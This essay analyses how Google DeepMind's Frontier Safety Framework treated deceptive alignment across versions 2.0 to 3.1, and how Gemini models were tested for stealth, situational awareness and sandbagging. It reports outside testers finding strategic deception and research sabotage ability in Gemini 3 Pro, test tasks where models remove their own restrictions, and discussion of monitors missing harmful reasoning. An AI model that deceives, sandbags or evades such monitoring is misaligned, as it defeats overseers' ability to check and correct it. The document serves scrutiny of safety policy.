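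In version 3.0 of the Framework, Google cited section 6 of the paper, on misalignment, in a footnote to a list of safeguards for models that can speed up AI research. Google kept the footnote in version 3.1 but applied the list to misalignment as well. The safeguards "may include measures such as" limits on what a model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training. The footnote contains only the reference to section 6.

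One can reasonably argue that this names interpretability indirectly. The words "such as" leave the list open, and a reader who follows the reference will find about ten pages on interpretability. Those pages also bear on the safeguards Google did list, since Shah and colleagues recommended that monitors use a model's internals and hoped interpretability would help people examine models before release. On this reading, Google did not need to repeat in the Framework what its researchers had already explained in detail.

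The case against is stronger. Section 6 is nearly 40 pages long and covers dozens of ideas, including removing speculation about dangerous AI from training data and designing agents that settle for the first adequate option. If the footnote made every technique in the section a planned safeguard, it would include the second of these, which Shah and colleagues did not expect to be worthwhile. The footnote also supports a list of measures that Google may use once a model reaches a threshold, and does not mention future research. In version 3.0, the entry for Level 2, where Google did promise such research, does not cite the paper.

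If Google releases a model covered by the list, the Framework would allow it to include a probe in its monitoring system. Google could also rely on access limits, a monitor that reads only text, ordinary audits and alignment training, without using interpretability at all. Neither the list nor the footnote would rule this out. The citation therefore shows that interpretability is among the methods Google might use, but it does not amount to naming interpretability as a future safeguard.

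## Version 3.0, September 2025: provisions marked as illustrative

Google published version 3.0 of the Framework on 22 September 2025, less than eight months after version 2.0. It kept the definitions of the two levels of instrumental reasoning but described the whole section on them as "illustrative only", which weakened the provisions written specifically for deception. Google also strengthened its rules for models that speed up AI research and required a safety case for these models that takes misalignment into account. These rules would cover some deceptive models.

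### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Deceptive Alignment" | "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)" |
| Risk covered | AI systems that "purposefully undermine human control" | AI agents that are "potentially misaligned and can become difficult to control" |
| Status | "An initial approach" | "Illustrative only" |
| Monitoring, in the main text | "An effective mitigation" | "One possible mitigation" |
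| Monitoring, in the entry for Level 1 | "Use it in high-stakes deployments" | "May be applied in high-stakes internal deployments" |
| Security against theft of the weights | No recommendation | An explicit statement that Google recommends none |
| Risk acceptance criteria | No mention | An explicit statement that there are none |
| Safety cases and control evaluations | A subsection | Nothing in this section |
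| Entry for Level 2 | "We are actively researching approaches" | The same sentence |
| "Future Work" list | Includes an approach to deception beyond monitoring | No list |

Some of the cautious wording in the right-hand column had already appeared in version 2.0, where Google called its section on deceptive alignment exploratory and wrote in its general account of safeguards that monitoring "may be applied". In version 3.0 it moved that phrase into the entry for Level 1, so the document no longer presented monitoring as the expected response anywhere.

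Google did not explain why it went from calling monitoring an effective safeguard to calling it a possible one. A plausible reason is that Korbak and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, had warned that year that a monitor of this kind can miss harmful reasoning. If Google had become less confident in monitoring, the new wording was more accurate. But a company that loses confidence in its only safeguard also needs a replacement or tighter limits on the model, and the section on misalignment contains neither.

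In version 3.0, the added word "internal" narrows the provision to models that Google uses itself. Under version 2.0, Google might also have counted an agent that a customer ran on important systems as a high-stakes deployment.

### What the new status changed

Risk acceptance criteria are the conditions under which Google treats a model's risk as low enough for further development or release. In version 3.0, a model that reaches no CCL meets them automatically. A model that reaches a level for misuse, or for machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meets them if Google judges its safeguards adequate. Google set no criteria for misalignment because those levels were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The document therefore would not class the risk as unacceptable even if testers concluded that a model had reached Level 2.

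Google also left misalignment off the list of domains in which it assesses new models. The four listed domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and ML R&D. In a footnote, Google cites misalignment's "exploratory nature" as the reason.

That reason is not convincing by itself, because Google also described its new threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory. It still kept manipulation on the list, recommended a security level for it and required a safety case before external release. It could have treated misalignment the same way. Under version 3.0, Google could test its models for stealth and situational awareness but did not have to.

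Outsiders can struggle to tell what such voluntary assessments are for. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers who read the safety case alongside the Framework and the model's documentation could not tell whether it had informed the decision to release the model or was only exploratory research.

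### What Google removed

Google dropped the subsection on safety cases and control evaluations from version 3.0, including the rule that a model reached Level 2 once its monitor could no longer pass such an evaluation. Google kept the definition of Level 2 but no longer indicated how it would decide whether a model had reached that level.

This was a smaller retreat than it may appear, because Google abandoned a plan rather than a firm duty. The subsection described what "AI developers should" do and the form that Google expected its approach to take. But it was the most demanding standard that Google had set for deception, and version 3.0 did not replace it for models that reach only an instrumental reasoning level.

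Google also removed a general provision that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold. That provision had been the clearest way to stop a model at Level 2 in version 2.0.

The promise of research on such models remained in the main text and the table. Google did not add a method or a deadline, or report any progress. It still said that research was under way, but it dropped the "Future Work" list, which had stated its intention to put the results into the Framework. The word "interpretability" does not appear in version 3.0.

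### The safety case for models that speed up AI research

In version 2.0, Google treated ML R&D as a form of misuse. Its main concern was that someone might use a stolen or released model to build other powerful AI systems. A model that reached one of the ML R&D capability levels already needed a safety case before general release, but Google mentioned only the likelihood and consequences of misuse as factors.

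Version 3.0 gave the ML R&D levels their own section. Google explained that models with these abilities may be better at undermining human control, and that companies may have a reason to deploy them more widely. It also noted that security against theft helps prevent a model from copying its own weights out of the company.

The process starts with safeguards such as auditing and alignment training, for which Google cited the April 2025 technical paper. Google then tests the safeguards, for instance through red teaming, and presents the results in a safety case. The safety case covers the likelihood and consequences of both misalignment and misuse, and may include evidence on whether the model itself could get around the safeguards. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before Google releases the model externally or deploys it internally on a large scale.

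A model can cause harm through internal use alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a model working inside Google could weaken the company's safety systems, leaving gaps that a later model might exploit. Version 3.0 is the first to require a safety case for large-scale internal use, but Google did not define "large scale" and exempted further development from the requirement.

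In the new safety case, Google may also consider a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to misbehave, which version 2.0 did not include as evidence. Google may accept weaker safeguards if misalignment seems improbable. Interpretability therefore has a more obvious role than before, because examining a model's internal workings might show whether it has harmful aims.

But accepting such evidence is risky, because a deceptively aligned model would also behave well in tests. Google avoided this problem in version 2.0 by assuming the worst about the model's aims.

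### Whether protection against deception grew

Google arguably replaced a suggestion with a requirement. In version 2.0, its only specific response to a deceptive model was an optional monitor. Under version 3.0, Google cannot release a model that reaches an ML R&D level to outside users, or use it internally at large scale, until a governance body has accepted a safety case that considers misalignment. The suggested safeguards also go beyond reading the chain of thought. They include limits on what a model can access, which would still help if its written reasoning became uninformative.

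On this view, the change of threshold also makes sense. A model that can do advanced AI research probably has the skills needed for deception, and its work would give it access to the systems where deception could do the most damage. Google merged the two areas in version 3.1. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research group GovAI, attributes the merger to the areas' presumably similar threats and safeguards.

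But the argument works only if a deceptive model also reaches an ML R&D level. The programming agent in the earlier example could be good enough at hiding its actions to reach Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 without speeding up Google's AI research. Google would then need no safety case on misalignment. If a customer ran the agent, even the suggested monitor would not apply, because the entry covers only internal deployments. If the agent reached Level 2, Google would be committed only to doing research.

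Google also made the lower of the two ML R&D thresholds harder to reach by excluding models that could speed up research but have not yet done so. In version 2.0, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In version 3.0, it covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and Google compares the acceleration with unspecified "historical rates".

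Taken literally, the new definition creates a timing problem. Google would probably have to use a model widely before the model substantially accelerated research, yet the safety case is supposed to come before large-scale internal use. Google can act earlier, because its risk assessments also cover whether a model "will meet" a threshold, and it can base its alerts on how quickly its own research is progressing. The protection would then depend on how well Google predicts that progress.

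Two of the changes that Stelling and colleagues criticized directly affect the new safety case. In version 2.0, Google wrote that a safety case "will be updated" after deployment, but in version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google also stopped naming the councils responsible for reviews, referring instead to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders don't know who must approve the safety case. Stelling and colleagues cautioned that such edits may change what a company discloses without changing what it does.

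Version 3.0 protects better than version 2.0 against a deceptive model that also transforms AI research, but less well against one that is only good at hiding. The loss is limited because version 2.0 contained few firm duties on deception. It is most serious at Level 2, where Google left the existing gap open and made the provisions less binding.

### How Google and the press described the change

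Flynn and colleagues wrote in their announcement that Google had "expanded" the Framework to address misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. They presented the exploratory approach to instrumental reasoning as part of the previous version and the further protocols for ML R&D as new.

That describes the ML R&D levels fairly, but it is incomplete. The instrumental reasoning levels were still in the document, and Flynn and colleagues did not mention that Google now called them illustrative. They also did not discuss monitoring or the search for alternatives, both of which Google DeepMind had covered when it announced version 2.0.

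There were similar omissions on subjects other than misalignment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks with what the companies told the public about each revision. It counted 32 material changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's Framework, of which 17 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 7 strengthened one and 8 added one. Google's announcement fully identified eight of the changes, all of them additions or improvements. For instance, Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, but did not mention that the threshold for accelerating AI research had lost its example of a doubled rate.

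These counts are approximate. Zhu used AI models to help with the first round of coding and to carry out the reliability checks, and no one else coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from the final ones on whether an announcement had identified a change fully or only in part. Zhu drew no conclusion about whether companies left things out deliberately.

Press coverage largely followed the announcement. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) led with models that might try to stop people from turning them off. That possibility comes from Google's blog post, but version 3.0 does not mention shutdown. *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported "greater scrutiny" of misalignment and correctly noted that some large internal deployments now needed a safety case.

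Neither outlet told its readers that the section on misalignment was illustrative. iTnews also reported, in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, that Google DeepMind had expanded its approach to misalignment "beyond exploratory measures". In fact, Google kept the exploratory approach in version 3.0 and added the word "exploratory" to its heading. The mistake is understandable, because the announcement mentioned that approach only in connection with the previous version.

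## Version 3.1, April 2026: firmer duties and no second level

Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. It dropped the label "illustrative only" and set out what it will do once a model can evade basic oversight. It also deleted Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 and the promise of research on models that monitoring cannot handle.

The company did little to publicise these changes. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the commentary by a GovAI researcher, version 3.1 is the only version that came without a press release. Google marked the 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues as updated on the same day, but it still opened by introducing the "third iteration" of the Framework.

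| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the provisions on deception | Illustrative | Part of the ordinary risk management process |
| Lower threshold | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Upper threshold | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | None |
| Testing of new models | Misalignment not on the list of domains | Required before the first release outside Google, with an exception for some low-risk releases |
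| Response at the lower threshold | Monitoring "may be applied" | Periodic risk assessments, and extra safeguards if Google finds the risk unacceptable |
| Risk acceptance criteria | None | Adequate safeguards, or a finding that dangerous tendencies are very unlikely |
| Security against theft of the weights | No recommendation | No recommended level, but Google must judge its security adequate |
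| Models that defeat monitoring | "We are actively researching approaches" | No mention |

### The same threshold in a lower class

Version 3.1 keeps Level 1 almost word for word as the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. A model still reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, but Google now classes the risk as significant rather than severe. It describes the TCL as a baseline above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", and reserves the word "severe" for the two ML R&D levels. A model reaches the higher of those when it can, at roughly the same cost, fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities.

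This ranking makes some sense. A model that can evade basic oversight but is mediocre at everything else may only do limited damage, while one that can replace a research team could affect every later model. But Google defines the TCL by what it cannot rule out, and the definition puts no upper limit on the harm. Google also does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The GovAI researcher raised that objection about the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it applies equally here.

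The lower class has practical effects beyond the missing safety case. Google sets alert thresholds, which give it time to prepare a response, only for CCLs. It will still run early warning evaluations for a model at the TCL, but it has not promised to act before a model reaches that level. The passage on informing governments also covers only models that have reached a CCL and pose an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The Framework would not commit Google to telling anyone outside the company if it found that a model could evade its oversight.

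### What Google has to do at the threshold

Once a model reaches the TCL, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of misalignment. These may consider the model's tendencies, its capabilities and the company's defences against misaligned models. Google does not say how often it will repeat them.

The assessments must cover high-risk internal use, which the glossary defines as work by Google employees that could enable severe threat scenarios, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating ML R&D. This is a better test than version 3.0's "large-scale" internal use, which was undefined, because even a single agent with access to the company's security systems could do a great deal of harm.

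Under version 3.1, Google will apply additional safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments, if it concludes that the risk from internal use is unacceptable without them. This is firmer than version 3.0, under which safeguards "may be applied", but the duty depends on Google's own finding about the risk. A model can reach the TCL and run without a monitor if Google judges the risk acceptable.

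Under version 3.1, Google will release a model at this threshold, or put it to high-risk internal use, only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The second version of the hypothetical programming agent was good at hiding but did not necessarily speed up AI research, so under version 3.0 Google could have put it to work on the company's security systems without a formal decision about misalignment. Under version 3.1 Google would need that decision first, if it had already tested the agent and knew what it could do.

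That condition matters because Google commits to testing a new frontier model at only one point, before its first external release. Companies often use models internally before they release them. Google writes that it conducts its risk management process throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test a model before using it on sensitive work, but the Framework doesn't say when it must. A model that Google never released could in principle do high-risk work without a full assessment. Further development is exempt from the approval rule.

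### Two routes to acceptance

Google can accept the risk from a model at the TCL in two ways. It can show that its safeguards have brought the risk of significant harm down to an acceptable level. Or it can find that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of such harm. In both cases it must also judge that its security is adequate. If D stands for adequate deployment safeguards, P for the finding about the model's propensities and S for adequate security, the rule is:

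S and (D or P)

The second option departs from version 2.0, in which Google relied on inability and control and did not argue from a model's alignment. In version 3.1, an alignment argument can be enough by itself, but only at the TCL. Once a model reaches an ML R&D level, Google may count favourable evidence about the model's tendencies but must still conclude that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

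A well-behaved model should not need the same restrictions as a hostile one, and having to ignore good evidence about a model's aims would waste Google's effort. But a model at the TCL has, by definition, enough situational awareness and stealth to cause concern, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful hidden aims. A model without such aims passes a set of behavioural tests 99% of the time, and a deceptive one, which usually recognises the tests, passes 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is:

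(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%

The tests have told Google almost nothing. Now suppose that researchers instead examine the model's activations, using a method that raises an alarm for 90% of deceptive models and 5% of harmless ones. If there is no alarm, the chance of deception is:

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

Evidence from a model's internals could therefore support the second route in a way that ordinary tests might not. The hard part would be establishing the 90%, because such methods are difficult to test on anything but staged deception.

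Google does not mention this possibility. It refers only to "information pertaining to model propensities", the severity of related events and, elsewhere, how often such events have happened before. This wording is broad enough to include a probe or a study of the model's internal computations, but it also allows Google to rely entirely on behavioural tests and an absence of past incidents. Google does not put a number on "very unlikely" either, so outsiders could not tell whether a fall from 5% to 0.6% would be sufficient.

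### The removal of Level 2

Version 3.1 ends its main text with a list of six changes. According to the entry on misalignment, Google merged the "previous exploratory" domain with ML R&D and outlined a process for mitigation and risk acceptance at the TCL. The list omits that Google also deleted a threshold and removed its mention of research on what to do when monitoring fails. Rijo noticed that the list also refers to several TCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, although the document defines only one.

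Google gave no reason for deleting Level 2, which depended on how well a monitor worked. One plausible explanation is that the residual risk assessment in version 3.1 covers how well safeguards work, so Google might have seen no need for a separate threshold.

This arrangement is stricter in at least one situation. Under version 3.0, the third version of the hypothetical agent, whose monitor caught only 600 of 1,000 attempts at sabotage, would have been at Level 2, with no safeguard specified. Under version 3.1, the agent is above the TCL. Google would have to find another safeguard that made the risk acceptable, such as cutting off the agent's access to the logs, or conclude that the agent was very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. If Google could do neither, it could not release the agent or use it for high-risk work.

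By removing Level 2, version 3.1 also removed the public acknowledgement that monitoring has a limit. While Level 2 existed, Google could report publicly whether a model had reached it, as it did for Gemini 2.5. A change from "not reached" to "reached" would have shown that the company could no longer rely on reading its model's outputs. Now an agent whose monitor catches 990 attempts in 1,000 has the same status as one whose monitor catches 600. The difference would appear only in the residual risk assessment, which the Framework does not commit Google to publishing.

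The ML R&D levels do not make up for the missing second level, although Google presents them as the upper tier of a single approach. A model that became much better at concealing its reasoning but contributed no more to AI research would remain at the TCL.

The deletion removes the most natural place in the Framework to mention interpretability. The promise in versions 2.0 and 3.0 was vague, but it concerned the problem that interpretability might solve, and a later version could have named a method. In version 3.1, Google instead writes that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that it may choose them when a model reaches a threshold. The only remaining link to interpretability is the footnote citing the April 2025 technical paper. The Framework no longer refers to the research directly, but this doesn't mean that Google has stopped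 it.

### The GovAI researcher's assessment

The GovAI researcher called version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement", mainly because of the TCLs and the stronger security that Google now recommends at the misuse thresholds. The researcher argued that earlier versions tied most safeguards to severe harm, whereas TCLs require Google to assess a model and respond in proportion before the risk becomes that serious. The researcher suggested that other companies consider doing the same.

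This praise needs a small qualification on deception. Google had used nearly the same definition for stealthy models since February 2025, so the earlier warning was not new in 2026. The improvement is that a model can now trigger an assessment of misalignment by being good at hiding, long before it transforms AI research.

The researcher was less satisfied with the definition itself, calling it "notably vague" and noting that Google does not specify which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The researcher also considered this TCL "arguably the most important" of the two to get right. The objection is fair, and it also applies to versions 2.0 and 3.0, which used the same wording.

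In a glossary footnote to the definition of a safety case, Google cites *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The paper, by Google DeepMind researchers, presents five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google may use these tests for the TCL, but the footnote does not confirm this, because a model at the TCL does not need a safety case. Google also does not give a score at which a model would reach the TCL.

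The GovAI researcher also found the new section on governance thin. In its single paragraph, Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but does not identify who can block a deployment or explain what happens when internal teams disagree. Outside experts may take part "as needed", but Google does not specify when that would be or what they would see. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

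These complaints matter especially for the second route to acceptance. Specialists can reasonably disagree about whether a model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, and the people making the decision work for the company that wants to use the model. Naming a decision-maker or requiring an outside review would make it harder to resolve every doubt in favour of release, though it would not settle the scientific question. The commentary does not discuss the deletion of Level 2.

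### Later versions

Google does not appear to have replaced version 3.1, which Rijo found was still the latest version in September 2026. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assessed more than the framework's thresholds. It added a broader assessment of loss of control and a separate assessment of the model's alignment, both under the heading "Loss of Control".

Google has committed to reviewing the Framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027, although it need not lead to a new version. A revision might draw on the roadmap Google DeepMind published in June 2026, which adds system-level safeguards in case alignment training fails. The company hopes to incorporate the roadmap into the Framework, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*.

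## How Gemini models were tested against these levels

In 2025 Google published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that none of the models had reached either level of instrumental reasoning. Google based these conclusions on how the models behaved in artificial tasks. Its testers also read some of the models' written reasoning, but did not use interpretability to judge whether a model had reached a level.

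### The stealth and situational awareness tests

Researchers at Google DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, the two abilities in the definition of Level 1.

In a stealth test, the model receives an objective that its overseers would object to and must achieve it without arousing suspicion. In one test, the model acts as a customer support agent that must handle as many requests as possible while following company rules. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises any it finds. To get the best score, the model has to understand how the checks work.

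The situational awareness tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular setting and act on its conclusions. Many tasks require the model to notice a restriction on itself and remove it. For example, a settings file may limit the model's output to less than the task requires, or a filter for swear words may prevent it from writing an angry email.

Google's testers generally gave a model 50 attempts at each test. They ran it with extra software that prompted it to reason step by step and reconsider its plans, so that a low score was less likely to reflect a poor set-up. They compared stealth scores with those of people who had done the same tests. A model solves a test when its score passes a set threshold. Deep Think solved the customer support test, matching human performance. Google expects a model to be competent in both sets of tests before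 placing it at Level 1, but does not state in its reports on Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro how many tests a model must solve.

Because the testers tell the model to pursue the hidden objective, a high score is evidence of ability only.

### From test scores to a safety case

Google DeepMind used the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a published safety case about scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned aims. The safety case covers the model's use inside Google. Let H be the claim that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, S that it is as stealthy as the most skilled people, and A that it has at least basic situational awareness. The argument is then:

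- If H, then both S and A.
- Either S is false or A is false.
- Therefore H is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Google needs to show only that one of the two abilities is missing.

The first premise comes from an analysis of three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

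Google relied on the tests for the second premise. In 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded in eight of the eleven situational awareness tests. Its best success rate was 42%, in a test where it had to give itself access to more tools. The testers noted that it often failed to understand its situation or find a credible strategy, and sometimes had trouble with long plans.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the stealth tests than on the situational awareness tests. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests but reached about 44% and 35% on the other two, which Google described as similar to human performance. The case that the model was harmless was therefore stronger for situational awareness than for stealth. This is uncomfortable for a developer because a model that understands its own tools and settings is also more useful.

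There is also a mismatch between the safety case, which is about severe harm, and the Framework's Level 1, which is about significantly undermining human control. A model with good but unexceptional stealth might be able to undermine control significantly without being able to cause severe harm, yet Google used the same tests for both. The mismatch matters more under version 3.1, where the threshold for these abilities explicitly concerns significant harm. If Google uses the same tests for that threshold, it may need a lower pass mark.

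### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examined the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering in which reviewers look for any credible doubt that could overturn a conclusion. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, acknowledging several weak points in the safety case and making the tests public, but they found serious problems with both premises.

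They disputed the first premise by pointing to disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a mistake in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one change passed ordinary controls and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

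These examples weaken the premise without refuting it. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Accidents show that normal checks sometimes miss a disastrous change, but not that someone could get one through on purpose. Still, Google DeepMind had claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found little evidence for this beyond a short paragraph of intuitive analogy. The two sources cited for the claim about basic situational awareness also supported only the weaker claim that this ability comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

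To assess the second premise, the reviewers compared how likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability with how likely they would be if it had the ability. As a ratio, where E is the observed failure and C is the claim that the model lacks the ability:

R = P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

A high R means the failure is good evidence of inability. The reviewers considered any exact figure too subjective to report in their main findings, so they gave verdicts in words instead. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities in these tests, but only weak support for the claim the safety case requires, which is that the model lacked them in real use.

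One reason for the difference is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Suppose that a model without the ability fails 98% of the time, and a capable model that tries its best fails 10% of the time. R is then 9.8. If the capable model has a 50% chance of failing on purpose, its overall failure rate rises to 55% and R falls to about 1.8, so a failed test would provide very little reassurance that a model lacks the ability.

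The reviewers developed their three most promising objections into "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original safety case is inadequate. In the first, which concerns the tests, they argued that Google DeepMind had not proved the absence of sandbagging, that the situational awareness tests covered a narrow range, and that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. It was also unclear what tools and accumulated information the model would have in real use. A more basic problem is that the tests measure behaviour, while the claim in the safety case is about what the model is internally capable of. The reviewers argued that behavioural tests are not enough for a decision with such high stakes when nobody can see how the system works.

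That objection is the best reason to want interpretability evidence here. If researchers could examine the computation behind a failed attempt, they might be able to tell whether the model lacked a skill or held it back. These tests would need their own validation, but they would add evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can review, and copies of one model may all make the same error. Reviewers can also tire of false alarms or trust the system too readily. This is a good reply to the analogy with employees, because an employee who attempts sabotage has few chances, while a model running across a large company might have thousands.

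In the third counter-case, the reviewers argued that testing a finished product alone is never enough in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies there must also show that they developed the product carefully and run their organisation safely. This objection applies to almost any AI developer's safety case, so it is less informative about the particular weaknesses of this one.

The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, which is stricter than the standard for exploratory research. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field and did not consider them unique to Google DeepMind. One of their practical complaints would apply even to a research paper. The safety case depends on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are actively trying to give them, so it should explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

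### The results in 2025

Google DeepMind continued the series with its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The table also includes the earlier results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Framework version | Situational awareness | Stealth | Levels 1 and 2 | Response on deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | At least one success in 3 of 11 tests | Low success rates in 3 of 5 tests, about 44% and 35% in the others | Not reached | None required |
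| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 2.0 | Solved 3 of 11 | Solved 1 of 4, with a fifth assumed solved | Not reached | None required; outside testing continued |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.0 | Solved 3 of 11 | Solved 1 of 4 | Not reached | None required; Google planned to keep looking for signs of sandbagging |

The first row is not directly comparable with the other two, because one success in 50 attempts does not necessarily count as solving a test.

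The stealth scores also look lower than they should. For Deep Think, Google left out one stealth test that earlier models had solved and assumed that Deep Think could solve it too. On that assumption, the model solved two of the five tests. The omitted test was probably Decision Sabotage, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest stealth score. If so, the score leaves out an ability related to one of the three threats in Google's analysis. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers to five stealth tests in one passage and four in another, and gives a score out of four.

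Deep Think matched human performance in the customer support test and came close to it in another stealth test, but made little progress in the remaining two. It did reasonably well on three situational awareness tests and struggled with most of the others. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had improved on the Gemini 2.5 Pro models but still lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness skills.

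Gemini 3 Pro's scores are more surprising. It solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but did no better overall at stealth and situational awareness. It improved noticeably on two situational awareness tests but did much worse than its predecessors on one of the stealth tests. The simplest explanation is that a model that gets better at hacking does not automatically get better at stealth. The testers may also not have found the best way to bring out the newer model's abilities, or the model may sometimes have held back. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

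For all three models, Google based its Level 2 verdict entirely on the model not having reached Level 1, so none of these verdicts required testing whether a monitor could catch the model.

"Not reached" is a strong conclusion for Level 1, because it means Google could rule out a serious threat to human control. Google reached this conclusion about Deep Think before outside specialists had finished testing the model for deceptive alignment. Google DeepMind wrote that its internal evaluations gave it confidence, and that the outside tests would show more about the model's tendencies and abilities.

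Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached a threshold for helping people with few resources develop weapons capable of causing mass casualties. It brought in eight internal and seven external experts to test the model, then added safeguards such as monitoring for misuse and action against abusive accounts. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before the launch. Google later found that the model had not reached the threshold. For deception, Google found the test results clear enough that it did not need such precautions.

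### When outside testers found deception

Outside testers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in situations where deception could help the model. The group that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro found that it was about as capable of scheming as other models and could not cause catastrophic harm by scheming. Google gave outside groups "black-box" access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks, so they could study its answers but not inspect its activations.

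The results for Gemini 3 Pro were more troubling. Outside testers found that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They tested whether the model would deceive a user or developer about its actions, and whether it would sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it.

Google's specialists reviewed the findings and accepted that deception could in rare situations affect users when the model works as an agent. But Google DeepMind considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

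Google relied on the inability argument, so it did not need to deny that the model sometimes deceived people, but its conclusion then depended entirely on the ability tests. If Gemini 3 Pro had deliberately underperformed on those tests, the evidence of deception would have been much more serious, and the testers would have had more reason to distrust the scores.

Another group tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. The model was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. The testers thought it was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way by itself, and Google's specialists agreed.

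### Evidence from written reasoning

Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in all areas of risk. For AI research and misalignment, its staff also read transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts and found several in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one situational awareness test, it wrote that the task was probably a test of its ability to change its own restrictions. In a stealth test, it noticed an inconsistency in the time on an email, guessed that this might come from a simulation and carried on without mentioning it.

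The testers found no examples of sandbagging, which is useful evidence, especially because the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test. But recognising a test is a first step towards deliberately failing it, and the checks could most easily catch a model that wrote down its intention to fail.

Google DeepMind also looked briefly at Gemini 3 Pro's outputs during training, and there too found a likely example of the model realising that it was being tested. In situations that seemed impossible or contradictory, the model sometimes expressed frustration, and once wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Google DeepMind took this work to show that searching large amounts of training text could reveal worrying behaviour.

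The Gemini 3 Pro report includes a separate study of whether people can read the model's chain of thought. Google's staff examined examples by hand and measured whether the reasoning seemed comprehensible and whether it seemed informative about the answer. They rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative, with no decline from the previous generation.

Google also said it had tried to avoid training the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. It penalised long reasoning but, with minor exceptions, calculated other rewards without looking at the reasoning. Google DeepMind concluded from the training methods and the readable transcripts that the chain of thought accurately reflected the model's reasoning in tasks the model could not do without it.

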